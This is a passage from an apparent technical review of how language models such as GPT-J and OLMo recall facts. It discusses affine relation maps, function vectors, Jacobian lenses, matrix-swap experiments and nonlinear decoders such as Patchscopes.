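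Some relations showed no sign of this step. Merullo and colleagues looked for the pattern across layers in six more tasks and did not find it in the three that are not one-to-one, which ask for an animal's category, a person's nationality and a country's language. Plurals, which they count as one-to-one, mostly lacked the pattern too. GPT-2 Medium answered more than 70% of the nationality and language questions correctly, so it must have produced those answers in another way. In GPT-J, however, the affine map predicts the languages of countries with a faithfulness of 88%. A relation may therefore be close to affine without a late step that turns the subject's token into the answer.

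### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, took their vectors from attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention sublayer. GPT-J has 448 of them. To find the ones that carry the task, Todd and colleagues used prompts with ten worked examples, such as pairs of antonyms:

1. They averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for the same task.
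2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. They put one head's average output back into a shuffled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They picked the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks and added up those heads' average outputs for one task.

The sum is that task's function vector. To test it, they added it to the state at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. Averaged over six tasks, the accuracies were:

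| Model | Query alone | Query with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples. The results vary widely by task. When the prompt contained only the query, GPT-J with the function vector added gave the correct answer for 83% of capitals and 48% of antonyms, but only 20% of past tenses.

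Adding the same vector makes the model give a different correct answer for each country, which looks like a translation. Todd and colleagues argue from three kinds of evidence that it isn't one.

Todd and colleagues' vectors stop working when added in the last third of the network, whereas those of Merullo and colleagues work best there. The drop shows that a function vector isn't yet in a form that the unembedding can use. Todd and colleagues conclude that the middle layers must process the vector nonlinearly, but the drop alone doesn't establish this, because a linear map could also produce it. If the layers after layer 9 multiplied everything by a fixed matrix M, adding v at layer 9 would add the constant Mv to the output, while adding v at the end would add v itself, which might do nothing useful.

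They also tested whether a function vector works just by raising the scores of likely answers. Applying the unembedding to the vector for capitals gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid as the top tokens, as one would expect of the constant in a translation. But when they built a new vector that matched the original's probabilities for the top 100 tokens, accuracy fell from 83% to 58% for capitals and from 48% to 5% for antonyms, so the original vector does more than favor those tokens. Matching the probabilities of all 50,000 tokens brought antonyms back to 40%. This result is hard to interpret, because a vector that matched every probability exactly might have to point in the same direction as the original.

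The remaining argument is that no single nonzero offset can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". As with symmetric relations in knowledge graphs, this argument holds only if subjects and objects share one set of vectors, and in a transformer they don't.

Days of the week give a version of the argument that avoids this problem. Todd and colleagues made one vector for "next item" and another for "previous item". Suppose that each vector only added a constant to the output state. Switching from "previous" to "next" would then change the score of each day by a fixed amount, whatever the input. For the input "Sunday", the switch must raise Monday relative to Saturday. For "Tuesday", it must raise Wednesday relative to Monday. Continuing in this way through all seven inputs gives a chain in which each day must gain more than the one before:

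Saturday < Monday < Wednesday < Friday < Sunday < Tuesday < Thursday < Saturday

No fixed amounts can satisfy this, so if both vectors work for the whole week, their effect on the output must depend on the input. The published GPT-J examples include correct answers with both vectors for Sunday and Monday, but do not cover the other five days.

The effects on individual tokens also suggest that the vector does more than add a fixed amount to each token's output score. For South Africa, the vector for capitals raised the log-probability of "Pret", the start of Pretoria, by 4.7 and that of "London" by 1.3, a difference of 3.4. If the vector changed each token's score by the same amount for every country, the difference would also be 3.4 for Syria. "London" rose by 2.2 for Syria, so "Pret" would have risen by 5.6, more than any token listed. The largest rise listed was 4.9, for "Damascus", and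 the other top tokens also belonged to Syrian cities. The final normalization, which rescales each output differently, may account for part of this.

All of this is consistent with the affine model, because each relation has its own W and b. A function vector could determine which W and b the network uses. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the state s is 1 for "on" and −1 for "no", and the output is rs, where r is 1 for the first-letter relation and −1 for the last-letter relation. Switching from the first-letter to the last-letter relation adds −2 to r for both words, but it changes the output by −2 for "on" and by 2 for "no". The output is therefore nonlinear in r and s together, although it is exactly linear in s for either fixed relation.

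### Later work on task vectors

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a single added vector can't do. The vectors it studies are similar to function vectors but come from a whole hidden state instead of selected heads. Dong and colleagues conjecture that such a vector acts like one worked example. In a simplified transformer without a softmax, one example with input x and answer y gives the prediction y(x·q) for a new query q, up to scale. Every prediction is then a multiple of y, which rules out most relations with many different answers. They report that these vectors also fail in practical language models on mappings that one example can't express in this way. But GPT-J gets most capitals right with its function vector, so the vector presumably also triggers recall of facts learned in training.

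Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) let the added vector depend on the query in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They run the model on a query with and without worked examples, and use regression to predict the difference between the two final states from h, the state without examples. The method adds the predicted difference, Wh, to h, which gives (I + W)h, a linear map instead of a translation. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task vectors. The earlier methods also differ in how they extract and insert the vector, so the gain doesn't come solely from replacing a constant vector with a matrix.

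It is unclear how widely function vectors work. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. The method for finding the attention heads is still changing. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task differs from the output expected from ordinary text, which avoids the search over interventions.

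### Inverting the affine map

To test the affine model, Hernandez and colleagues used the edit behind the causality score, which changes the subject state for France so that the model should answer "Berlin". Let s and o be the states for France, and s′ and o′ those for Germany. With the scale factor included, subtracting the affine equation for France from the one for Germany cancels b and gives

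s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues drop the factor 1/β from their edit because larger edits worked better. In GPT-J, where β is 2.25, this makes the edit 2.25 times as long as the one they would get by inverting the map they use for prediction.

They also don't use the full inverse of W. A singular value decomposition factors W into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation (the rotations may include reflections). The amounts of stretch are the singular values, and inverting W means dividing by them. Suppose two of them are 2 and 0.01, and o′ − o has components 2 and 0.1 along the matching output directions. If the 0.1 is only an error, because F isn't exactly affine, the full inverse turns these components into 1 and 10, so the error dominates the edit. Setting the second component to zero leaves 1 and 0, which removes the error.

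A low-rank inverse does this by keeping only the largest singular values. For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues kept between 17 and 243 of the 4,096, depending on the relation, and 68 for capitals. The causality score rose as they kept more, up to about 256, and then began to fall. Faithfulness stayed stable, as one would expect, because prediction multiplies by the small singular values instead of dividing by them.

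With the best layer and rank for each relation, the causality score averages 81% across relations in GPT-J. For a reasonable upper limit, Hernandez and colleagues use an oracle that replaces the whole state for France with the state for Germany instead of computing an edit. On the relations for which they plot both, the edits do about as well as the oracle, and the two scores rise and fall together from layer to layer. Replacing s with o′, or with the unembedding row for the new object, gave different results from the edit, so the edit doesn't simply write "Berlin" into the position of "France".

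We also need the oracle to interpret failures. Even a perfect substitute for s may fail in a late layer, because later positions keep the information about France that they have already received. A low causality score in such a layer is evidence against W only if the oracle still succeeds there.

Causality and faithfulness have a correlation of 0.84 across relations. This is partly due to tuning, because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two scores agree. The correlation is 0.58 at β = 1, and 0.74 if β stays at 2.25 but the layer and rank are chosen for faithfulness instead of causality. So relations that score higher on one measure do tend to score higher on the other, though the tendency is weaker than 0.84 suggests.

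### Why more edits succeed than predictions

Causality is higher than faithfulness for 44 of the 46 relations with published scores, often by a wide margin:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Country, capital city | 88% | 99% |
| Country, currency | 58% | 98% |
| Task, tool | 29% | 76% |
| Person, mother | 14% | 39% |
| Company, CEO | 6% | 31% |
| Adjective, comparative | 98% | 94% |
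| Star, constellation | 41% | 27% |

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that an affine approximation can be good enough for an edit even when it doesn't fully capture the computation. An edit might be easier than a prediction.

Predicting a capital requires computing the answer from s alone, whereas an edit starts from o′, an output state that already produces the new answer, and only requires a change in s that leads to o′. The constant b also cancels in the edit, so an error in b can ruin a prediction without affecting the edit. The main comparison also favors causality because it uses the layer with the highest causality score.

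The most important reason is probably that the network's later layers still compute the answer after an edit, and they may output "Berlin" for a wide range of states near or beyond the one for Germany. When the affine map is used for prediction, it replaces those layers, so its errors go straight into the answer.

The earlier example of F(x) = tanh(2x), with subjects at 1 and −1, shows how this can happen. The map estimated at 1 gives the wrong sign at −1, so it fails the faithfulness test. To edit the subject at 1 to give the other answer, we divide the desired change of −1.93 by the slope of 0.14, which gives −13.7. This moves the state to −12.7, far past the other subject, but F is almost exactly −1 there. The edit succeeds even though the map is badly wrong about the size of the change needed and F is far from affine over this range.

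Something similar may happen in GPT-J. For capitals, W underestimates the change in output between two subjects by the factor of 4.2 given earlier. If that ratio holds in the directions that the low-rank inverse keeps, the edit moves the state about four times as far as needed to match Germany's in those directions, and leaves out the remaining differences between the two countries. The model's answer of "Berlin" then shows that W gives the right direction for the edit, but not that the edited state resembles Germany's, although Hernandez and colleagues describe it as an approximation of s′.

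### What a successful intervention can establish

Adding a constant vector v partway through a network changes the output from G(h) to G(h + v), where h is the state at that point and G is the rest of the network. The vector is the same for every subject, but G is nonlinear, so the effect on the output can differ between subjects. A successful addition therefore doesn't show that o ≈ s + b. For function vectors in GPT-J, G includes about 18 layers. The vectors that Merullo and colleagues used come much closer to adding a constant to the output, but they act on a late state at the last position, after the model has brought the subject there.

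Editing s tests the right variable, and a high causality score is good evidence that GPT-J uses the directions that W picks out. But a change in the top token doesn't show whether F is affine or is flat around each subject and steep between subjects.

Smaller edits could make that distinction. If F is affine, half an edit should produce half the change in the whole output state, and two edits together should produce the sum of their separate changes. In the tanh example, half the edit takes the state to −5.8, where the output is almost exactly −1, so it produces nearly the whole change. The same test on GPT-J would require comparing output states instead of only checking the top token. The oracle could again serve as a control, by moving the state for France halfway toward the actual state for Germany.

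## Comparing relations with one another: is the relation in the matrix or in the constant?

For France, the affine map for capitals should lead to "Paris" and the affine map for currencies to "euro". Both maps start from much the same subject state, so the difference must lie in the matrix, in the constant or in both. The shared-matrix model attributes all of the difference to the constant. Researchers can't test this with a single relation, so they have compared relations by applying one relation's map to another's subjects, by estimating a matrix without using any relation, and by pairing one relation's matrix with another's constant.

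### Paris, Tokyo, the euro and the yen

The made-up scores below show how the constant could be enough to tell two relations apart. The first two columns are the scores that the shared matrix and the unembedding produce from the states for France and Japan. The last two are the scores that the constants for the two relations add.

| Token | France | Japan | Capital | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
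| Paris | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| euro | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| yen | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

To score answers for the capital of France, we add the France and capital columns, which gives "Paris" 10, "euro" 6, "Tokyo" 5 and "yen" 1. We need both columns because the France column alone ties "Paris" with "euro", and the capital column, which is the constant, ties "Paris" with "Tokyo". If we add the currency column instead of the capital column, "euro" gets 10 and "Paris" gets 6.

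This works only if the country's own scores put the right capital above the other capitals. If Ivory Coast's own scores were 5 for "Paris", because of the country's history with France, and only 3 for its actual capital, Yamoussoukro, the capital constant would add 4 to both, and "Paris" would still score higher, 9 to 7.

Affine maps do make this sort of mistake. Rohweder and colleagues estimated maps for the capitals and largest cities of 22 countries. OLMo 3 itself named all of these cities correctly, but the maps' errors included Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. The maps made these errors even though each relation had its own matrix, which could in principle have avoided them by giving more weight to whatever in the state identifies the capital.

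### Applying one relation's map to another's subjects

Christ and colleagues applied the map for each of the 47 relations to the subjects of every other relation. They scored the maps against the true objects, so the score they call "faithfulness" is accuracy. Most maps worked best on their own relation and poorly on others, but several scored above 0.7 on a relation they didn't come from.

Some of these overlaps are easily explained by similar meanings. The dataset has separate relations for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait, and the three maps are largely interchangeable. Other overlaps are more superficial. The map for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

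To look for more overlaps, Christ and colleagues built a larger collection of 79 relations, many of which share a type of answer. The maps fell into groups. Maps that output countries tended to work on one another's subjects, whether landmarks or languages, and so did maps that output antonyms. Another group contained relations with little in common except that the map can more or less copy the subject, such as those from computer chips to their manufacturers or from theorems to the mathematicians they are named after. Unexpectedly, the gender relations split into one group about roles and another about people's names, and the maps for relations about age didn't transfer to each other at all. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar groups.

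Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract properties rather than specific relations. On this reading, a map estimated from cities and their countries extracts the property "country of", so it will also return the country associated with a first name.

The evidence for this is stronger for countries than for gender. The gender maps score around 0.65 on one another's relations, but these relations have only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5.

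The experiment also can't show whether the relation is in the matrix or the constant, because it moves both together. If the relations share a matrix, the constant for "country of" raises the scores of all countries, and the matrix favors the country that goes with the subject. If each property instead has its own matrix, the country matrix extracts the country from any kind of subject. Both cases would produce the same groups. The low scores don't distinguish the two cases either, because the capital map applied to France gives "Paris", which is the wrong answer to a question about language whether or not the two relations share a matrix.

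### Compressing 47 maps

Christ and colleagues also asked how much the matrices have in common. In place of 47 separate maps, with about 788 million parameters, their compact decoder uses a tensor network, a set of small arrays that multiply together to produce each map. In the simplest version, the matrix for a relation is a weighted sum:

W = c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + cₖMₖ

The matrices M are the same for every relation, and the weights c come from a vector that represents the relation. Each M compresses the subject state to a few dimensions and later expands the result. With 100 dimensions each for the subject and object and k = 8, which is within the range they tried, the network has about 932,000 parameters.

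Networks with fewer than a million parameters reproduced the training facts better than maps that Christ and colleagues had compressed one relation at a time. The relations therefore share structure that separate compression misses. But sharing a few matrices doesn't mean that all the relations share a single one. The experiments don't include a network in which only the constant can change between relations, although it would be easy to build.

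The networks did much worse on facts they hadn't seen. Christ and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs and compared the network with a rule that always gives the relation's most common object. Across the 79 relations, the network averaged 0.42 and the rule 0.30. The network scored higher than the rule on 49 relations, the same on 8 and lower on 22.

They then held whole relations out of training, so the network had to produce a map for each from the relation's vector alone. It did better than always guessing the most common object on 15 of 20 new relations, but it succeeded only where the map of a very similar training relation would have worked just as well.

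Arithmetic was the exception. On 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", the network averaged 0.96 on relations held back from training. This may be a case where a shared matrix really is enough. Suppose that the output state for "x plus k" is (x + k, 1), and that the unembedding row for the number y is (2y, −y²). The score of y is then

2y(x + k) − y²

which is highest at y = x + k. Changing "plus 6" to "minus 3" changes k, which only changes the constant. Whether GPT-J represents numbers in this way is another matter, but the example shows that success across many arithmetic relations doesn't require many different matrices.

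### A matrix estimated without the relation

If one matrix serves every relation, it should be possible to estimate it without mentioning any of them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that could supply such a matrix, although they designed it for a different purpose. Their Jacobian lens averages the derivatives of final-layer states with respect to a middle-layer state:

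J = mean of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(middle state at position t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, all positions t, and every position t′ from t onward. Multiplying a hidden state by J and applying the unembedding gives a ranking of the tokens that the state tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. Each layer has one J and no constant. Geva and colleagues used a simpler method, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer state. This amounts to setting J to the identity.

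Anthropic says in its summary of the work that once "France" is active among the representations that the lens picks out, its model Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. One would expect this if several relations start from one representation of the subject. But Anthropic also reports that Claude can still recall simple facts when researchers suppress these representations, so ordinary recall may not depend on them.

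Rohweder and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens to particular kinds of subject. Their entity lens for countries uses eight reference countries in the prompt "{} is known for" and averages the Jacobians at those countries. The calculation involves no capitals, no currencies and no question about either. They tried two versions:

- mean of Jᵢs
- mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ), which removes what the subject has in common with the references

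The subtraction can remove the answer itself. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of the token "French" was 47 when none of the eight references were French, but 665 when all of them were. Without the subtraction, the median rank stayed between 55 and 82.

They used the lens to explain why affine maps are much more faithful for some relations than for others. In OLMo 3 7B, the map for capitals matches the model's answer 87.5% of the time, and the map for people's fathers only 7.5% of the time. For each of 28 relations, they recorded how highly the lens ranked the model's answers. The ranks below are medians over subjects, converted from the published logarithms.

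| Relation | Subjects per object | Rank of the answer | Faithfulness of the affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, country | 1.3 | 3 | 89% |
| Country, capital city | 1.0 | 7 | 88% |
| Person, native language | 30.6 | 49 | 92% |
| Landmark, continent | 189.4 | 270 | 92% |
| Person, father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7% |
| Person, university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 59% |
| Country, currency | 1.3 | 31,000 | 40% |
| Company, CEO | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5% |

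Using the version with the subtraction, they found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the lens score and faithfulness across the 28 relations. They infer that an affine map works to the extent that the subject's state already makes the answer prominent, and that this depends more on the subject than on the relation. To check this against a measure that doesn't use the lens, they had OLMo write freely about the subjects of 14 relations. The lens put the right answer in its top five more often for relations whose answers came up in the text (a correlation of 0.57).

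This fits the shared-matrix model, although that model only requires "euro" to score higher than "yen" and the other currencies for France. Rohweder and colleagues rank the answer against the whole vocabulary, so a rank of 31,000 for currencies might mean that the state barely distinguishes one currency from another, or that it distinguishes them well but gives them all low ranks. Ranking each answer only among the relation's possible objects would show which is the case.

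### How solid is the correlation?

With 28 relations, a few can change the correlation a lot. OLMo's tokenizer makes the space before a year a separate token, so for two relations about presidents, the first token of the answer was always a space. The affine map's prediction matched the model's every time, which gave a meaningless faithfulness of 100%. Rohweder and colleagues noticed this and moved the space into the prompt. Without this correction, the correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

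The faithfulness scores are also somewhat generous because they cover every subject in a relation, including those used as references and worked examples. This is in addition to the tuning on scored subjects described earlier.

In six other models, the correlation was lower, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 with the original prompt and rose to 0.66 when Rohweder and colleagues put a line break before the subject to avoid unusually large hidden states at the first position. Across eight versions of the prompt, it varied from 0.24 to 0.73. The plain logit lens gave a higher correlation than the entity lens in GPT-J (0.47) and Qwen3 8B (0.79), but a much lower one in OLMo (0.21). Faithfulness may well depend on what the subject's state favors in other models too, but the best way to measure this varies between them.

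### Few answers, rare facts and ambiguous names

The number of subjects that share an object, which Rohweder and colleagues call object cardinality, explains some of the exceptions. The affine map for continents is 92% faithful, although the lens ranks the answers only around 270th. This relation has very few possible answers, and Merullo and colleagues left it out of their study of pretraining data because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. The relations for fathers, mothers and CEOs have hundreds of different answers, and their maps do even worse than their lens ranks would predict. Controlling for cardinality and for how common the answer tokens are raises the correlation slightly, to 0.78, so these factors don't account for the correlation.

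Universities are an exception because scoring uses only the first token, and OLMo's answer begins with "University" for 54 of the 91 people. The problem is worse for parents, because about 60% of the different mothers and fathers in the dataset share a first token with at least one other.

The lens's output can also match the wrong meaning of a subject's name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gives "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gives "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing". Rohweder and colleagues partly attribute the lens's poor performance within relations to such errors. When they compared individual facts instead of whole relations, the median correlation was only 0.24. A low faithfulness score may therefore result from an ambiguous name rather than a nonlinear relation.

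One likely reason the state for France favors "Paris" so strongly is that the two words appear together so often. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations occurred in the same stretch of training text. In the OLMo models, a relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with its causality score. Causality scores averaged above 90% once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In intermediate versions of the OLMo models, relations above the threshold scored highly even early in training.

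These are correlations, and testing the cause would require training models on altered data. Rohweder and colleagues found weaker correlations with faithfulness in OLMo 3: 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. They used a different score and counted whole documents, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Frequency isn't the only factor. OLMo-7B correctly names the constellation for 84% of stars, even though each star and its constellation co-occur only about 21 times on average. The causality score is only 44%, so although the model can evidently recall these facts, no single affine map captures how it does so for most of them. The unusual names of stars may be part of the reason.

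### Swapping the matrices

The most direct test combines the constant from one relation with the matrix from another. Rohweder and colleagues split each map into the subject term βWs and a constant, following the convention of recomputing the constant for each β. They kept the constant for capitals but took the subject term from the map for largest cities. If the two relations share a matrix, the answer should still be the capital.

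The comparison requires two relations with the same subjects but different answers. It used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil, and 24 athletes, each with a sport and a playing position. OLMo 3 correctly names both the capital and the largest city for all 22 countries. The table gives the number of correct answers from each combination.

| Constant | Subjects | Own subject term | Subject term of the paired relation | Entity lens | Constant alone |
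|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The capital constant combined with the subject term for largest cities gives 12 correct capitals, as many as with its own subject term. The original map also got 11 of these right. The constant alone gives none, so the information about the country must come from the subject term. Using a different country's entity lens also gives no correct answers.

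The constant seems to distinguish surprisingly similar relations. Of 22 countries, the subject term for largest cities gives the correct largest city for 12 with its own constant and the correct capital for 12 with the capital constant. At least two countries must therefore be right both times. Their subject term is the same in both cases, so the constant alone determines whether the answer is, say, Canberra or Sydney. Rohweder and colleagues estimated the constant from other countries, so it must favor capitals in general over large cities in general, not just the capitals used to estimate it.

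The swap works less well in the other direction, where the subject term for capitals preserves only 8 of the 12 largest-city answers. To see how much the results depend on the choice of references, they also estimated the constants from 500 random sets of references that excluded the test subjects. On average, the swap then lost about one country out of 22 for capitals and two for largest cities, and between one and two athletes out of 24. The losses are small but occur in all four relations.

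The choice of relations favors the shared-matrix model. The answers to both capital and largest city are prominent cities, so the matrices for these two relations could be similar even if those for capitals and currencies are not. Position and sport are also closely related, since an athlete's position often reveals the sport. When Rohweder and colleagues took the subject term from a prompt about currencies, the number of correct capitals fell from 12 to 6 and of correct largest cities from 12 to 5. If currencies and capitals shared a matrix, the number of correct capitals should not have fallen.

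However, the swap asks for slightly more than the shared-matrix model does. Let W be the matrix for capitals, W′ the matrix for currencies and s̄ the average country. Replacing one with the other changes the output by

β(W′ − W)s = β(W′ − W)s̄ + β(W′ − W)(s − s̄)

The first term on the right is the same for every country, so a different constant could cancel it. Only the second term contradicts the shared-matrix model. The subject term for currencies might, for example, raise the scores of all currencies by a fixed amount, which would spoil some capitals without showing that the matrices treat countries differently. Using the currency Jacobians in the constant as well would remove this problem:

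mean of f(sᵢ) + β · mean of J′ᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where f(sᵢ) is the output state for the capital of reference country i and J′ᵢ is the Jacobian for its currency. If accuracy recovered, much of the loss would have come from the constant. If it stayed at 6 out of 22, the case against a shared matrix would be much stronger.

The maps are also rather weak in this experiment. They get only 12 of 22 countries right, 7 of the 9 from the original dataset and 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which are less common in text. Rohweder and colleagues set β to 3 after looking at earlier results for the same athletes and some of the same countries. Two other possible tests failed because the maps gave too few correct answers to preserve. The currency map was right for only one of 10 countries. Mothers and fathers would have made an excellent pair, since they share 748 subjects and have the same kind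 of answer, but both maps are only about 7% faithful.

### Adding up the evidence inside the network

An affine map summarizes many layers at once. One can also look for separate subject and relation contributions in the components that write to the final state. *Summing Up the Facts* does this for Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts about 10 relations. Because the final state is a running sum, one can calculate each component's effect on each token's score separately, apart from the final normalization. For an attention head, one can also split this effect into the part that comes from the subject's tokens and the part that comes from the relation's tokens.

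The researchers distinguished four sources of the correct answer's score:

| Source | What it adds | Share of the correct answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | facts about the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | possible answers to the question | 24% |
| Mixed heads | both | 27% |
| MLPs at the last position | possible answers to the question | 30% |

Subject heads often raise facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. One of them raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from. For a prompt about the capital of a country, relation heads raise many cities by amounts that hardly depend on the country. Both effects are visible in the model's final ranking. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top token is "France", followed by "Belgium", which is a country but the wrong one, and "Paris", which is the tower's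 city rather than its country.

This looks very much like the table of scores for France and Japan, with subject heads supplying the country's column and relation heads and MLPs supplying the constant. The important finding is that some contributions depend mainly on the subject and others mainly on the relation. The fact that they add up is less informative, because contributions always do in a transformer.

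The separation isn't complete, though. How strongly several subject heads attend to the subject depends on the question. A head that multiplies the subject state s by a matrix V and attends to it with weight a adds aVs, so when a changes between relations, W changes too. The researchers found only a few heads whose attention changed in a clearly sensible way, such as one that attends more to the subject when the requested answer is a country or city. Mixed heads also make the separation less clear, because they often get the correct answer indirectly through the relation's words as well.

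A larger model, Pythia-6.9b, seems to do more of this mixing. One of its relation heads raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to words such as "sport". When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the subject, the head raised the same sports for everyone. Treating the contributions as independent may therefore become less accurate as models grow.

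### Where one matrix is likely to be enough

The case for a shared matrix is strongest for well-known subjects and closely related questions. The constant can switch OLMo's answer between a country's capital and its largest city, and much of what Pythia-2.8b adds to an answer's score depends on the subject alone or the relation alone. The evidence is much weaker for relations as different as capitals and currencies, where the only swap tested halved the number of correct answers.

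Relations between word forms are a harder case. Xia and Kalita found that GPT-J's maps for these relations remained 90% faithful without their constants. If all the maps had the same matrix and no constant, they would give the same output for "create" whether the question was about "creation" or "creator". The difference between these relations must therefore be in their matrices, although part of it could still be a fixed contribution like that of Ws̄. The entity lens doesn't apply here, because verbs and adjectives aren't "known for" anything.

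A shared matrix also can't work for every relation. It makes each answer's score the sum of a subject score and a relation score, and no such sum can give the correct first and last letters of both "on" and "no". The matrix could still be nearly the same for most facts about countries or athletes, and differ more for questions about spelling or grammar. Testing this would take many more pairs of relations with the same subjects, including some pairs with the same kind of answer and some with different kinds.

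## What nonlinear decoders add and what they can show

GPT-J can name the CEOs of many companies, but Hernandez and colleagues found no affine map that could do the same. The model named 69 CEOs correctly (a table in the paper puts the average at about 90), and none of their five approximations matched its answers more than 6% of the time. This held at every layer and for different random choices of the eight example companies. They conclude that GPT-J decodes CEOs in a more complicated, nonlinear way. They suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

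Some affine map almost certainly reproduces all these answers, because the dataset's 298 companies are few enough for one to fit exactly. The experiment shows only that five ways of estimating a map from at most eight companies fail to produce one that works for the others. Nonlinearity in F could cause this failure, but so could several other things.

### Other explanations for the CEO result

| Explanation | What would exclude it |
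|---|---|
| The estimate of the map is poor | A map trained on hundreds of companies also fails on new ones |
| s comes from the wrong layer | A well-estimated map fails at every layer |
| Nearly every company has a different CEO | The map fails even when it only has to choose among a few names |
| Company names are ambiguous | The map fails on companies with unmistakable names |
| The first token carries little information | The map fails when the prompt supplies the first name and only the surname is missing |

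Poor estimation is a serious possibility, since the averaged Jacobian can miss a good affine map and eight companies are too few to fit one by regression. Almost a third of the edits to s also succeed for CEOs, so W must capture some directions that matter. The search over layers doesn't test this explanation much, because it used the same estimator at every layer. A better test would need a model that knows far more CEOs than GPT-J.

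The number of different CEOs can't be the whole explanation. Nearly every verb has its own past tense and nearly every adjective its own antonym, yet the affine map scores 95% on past tenses and 69% on antonyms. A past tense usually resembles its verb, though, while a company's name rarely hints at who runs it. A different answer for every subject may matter mostly when nothing about the subject points to the answer.

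Ambiguity is probably a smaller problem here. "Target" is also an ordinary word, but the worked examples in the prompt show that the names refer to companies.

Scoring answers by their first token could raise or lower the score. The names of the 287 CEOs in the dataset begin with only 208 different tokens, so the map can match some answers by luck. But s might represent a particular person, and getting from that person to the token "Tim" might take a further nonlinear step, which would lower the score.

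### Three kinds of nonlinear decoder

If affine maps do fail on CEOs, a nonlinear decoder could mean F, the model's own remaining layers. It could also mean a probe, such as a small neural network that researchers train to predict the answer from s. Or researchers could move s into a different prompt and have the language model describe what s contains.

The difference matters because s may not contain the answer. Suppose s only identifies the company, as a serial number would, and a later MLP contains a table of companies and their CEOs. F would then output the correct CEO for every company, but nobody could find the name by examining s. A probe has no access to that table, so if it correctly predicts the CEOs of companies it wasn't trained on, and nobody could have guessed them, then s must contain the names in some form.

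Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed the method of moving the state to another prompt. To check whether the state for France contains its capital, one would:

1. Run the model on some text that mentions France and save the state at "France" after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on "The capital of X is" up to a chosen layer.
3. Replace the state at "X" with the saved one, transforming it first if necessary.
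4. Run the remaining layers and read the answer.

The affine model is a special case of this procedure. Its transformation is βWs + b, and the result goes into the final layer, so no further layers act on it.

Without any training data, this method did significantly better than trained probes on six of 12 factual and commonsense tasks and about equally well on five others. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used it to predict the model's next token from intermediate states, and compared it with an affine map trained for each layer. From layer 10 onward, their method was more accurate in all four models tested, including GPT-J. The remaining layers therefore seem to extract information that the affine map misses. However, each layer had one map for all kinds of text, so we can't infer from this comparison how a separate map for each relation would have done.

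Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the replacement can add information of their own. An early state for France may contain little more than the word itself, but when it is put into the capital prompt, the later layers can look up Paris as they normally would. A correct answer then shows only that the state identifies France well enough for the rest of the model to find its capital. The problem is worse if a stronger model decodes the state, because the answer may come from facts stored in that model.

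Inserting the state at a later layer reduces the problem, because fewer layers remain for a lookup. If a company's state produced the right CEO with only a few layers remaining, the state would probably already contain the name. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model also needs some layers to move the name to the last position.

### Selecting one attribute from many

A network can use nonlinear operations to pick out an answer and still be affine in s. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction in which this happens, although that isn't its main purpose. In the construction, each of R relations randomly pairs N subjects one-to-one with the same N attributes.

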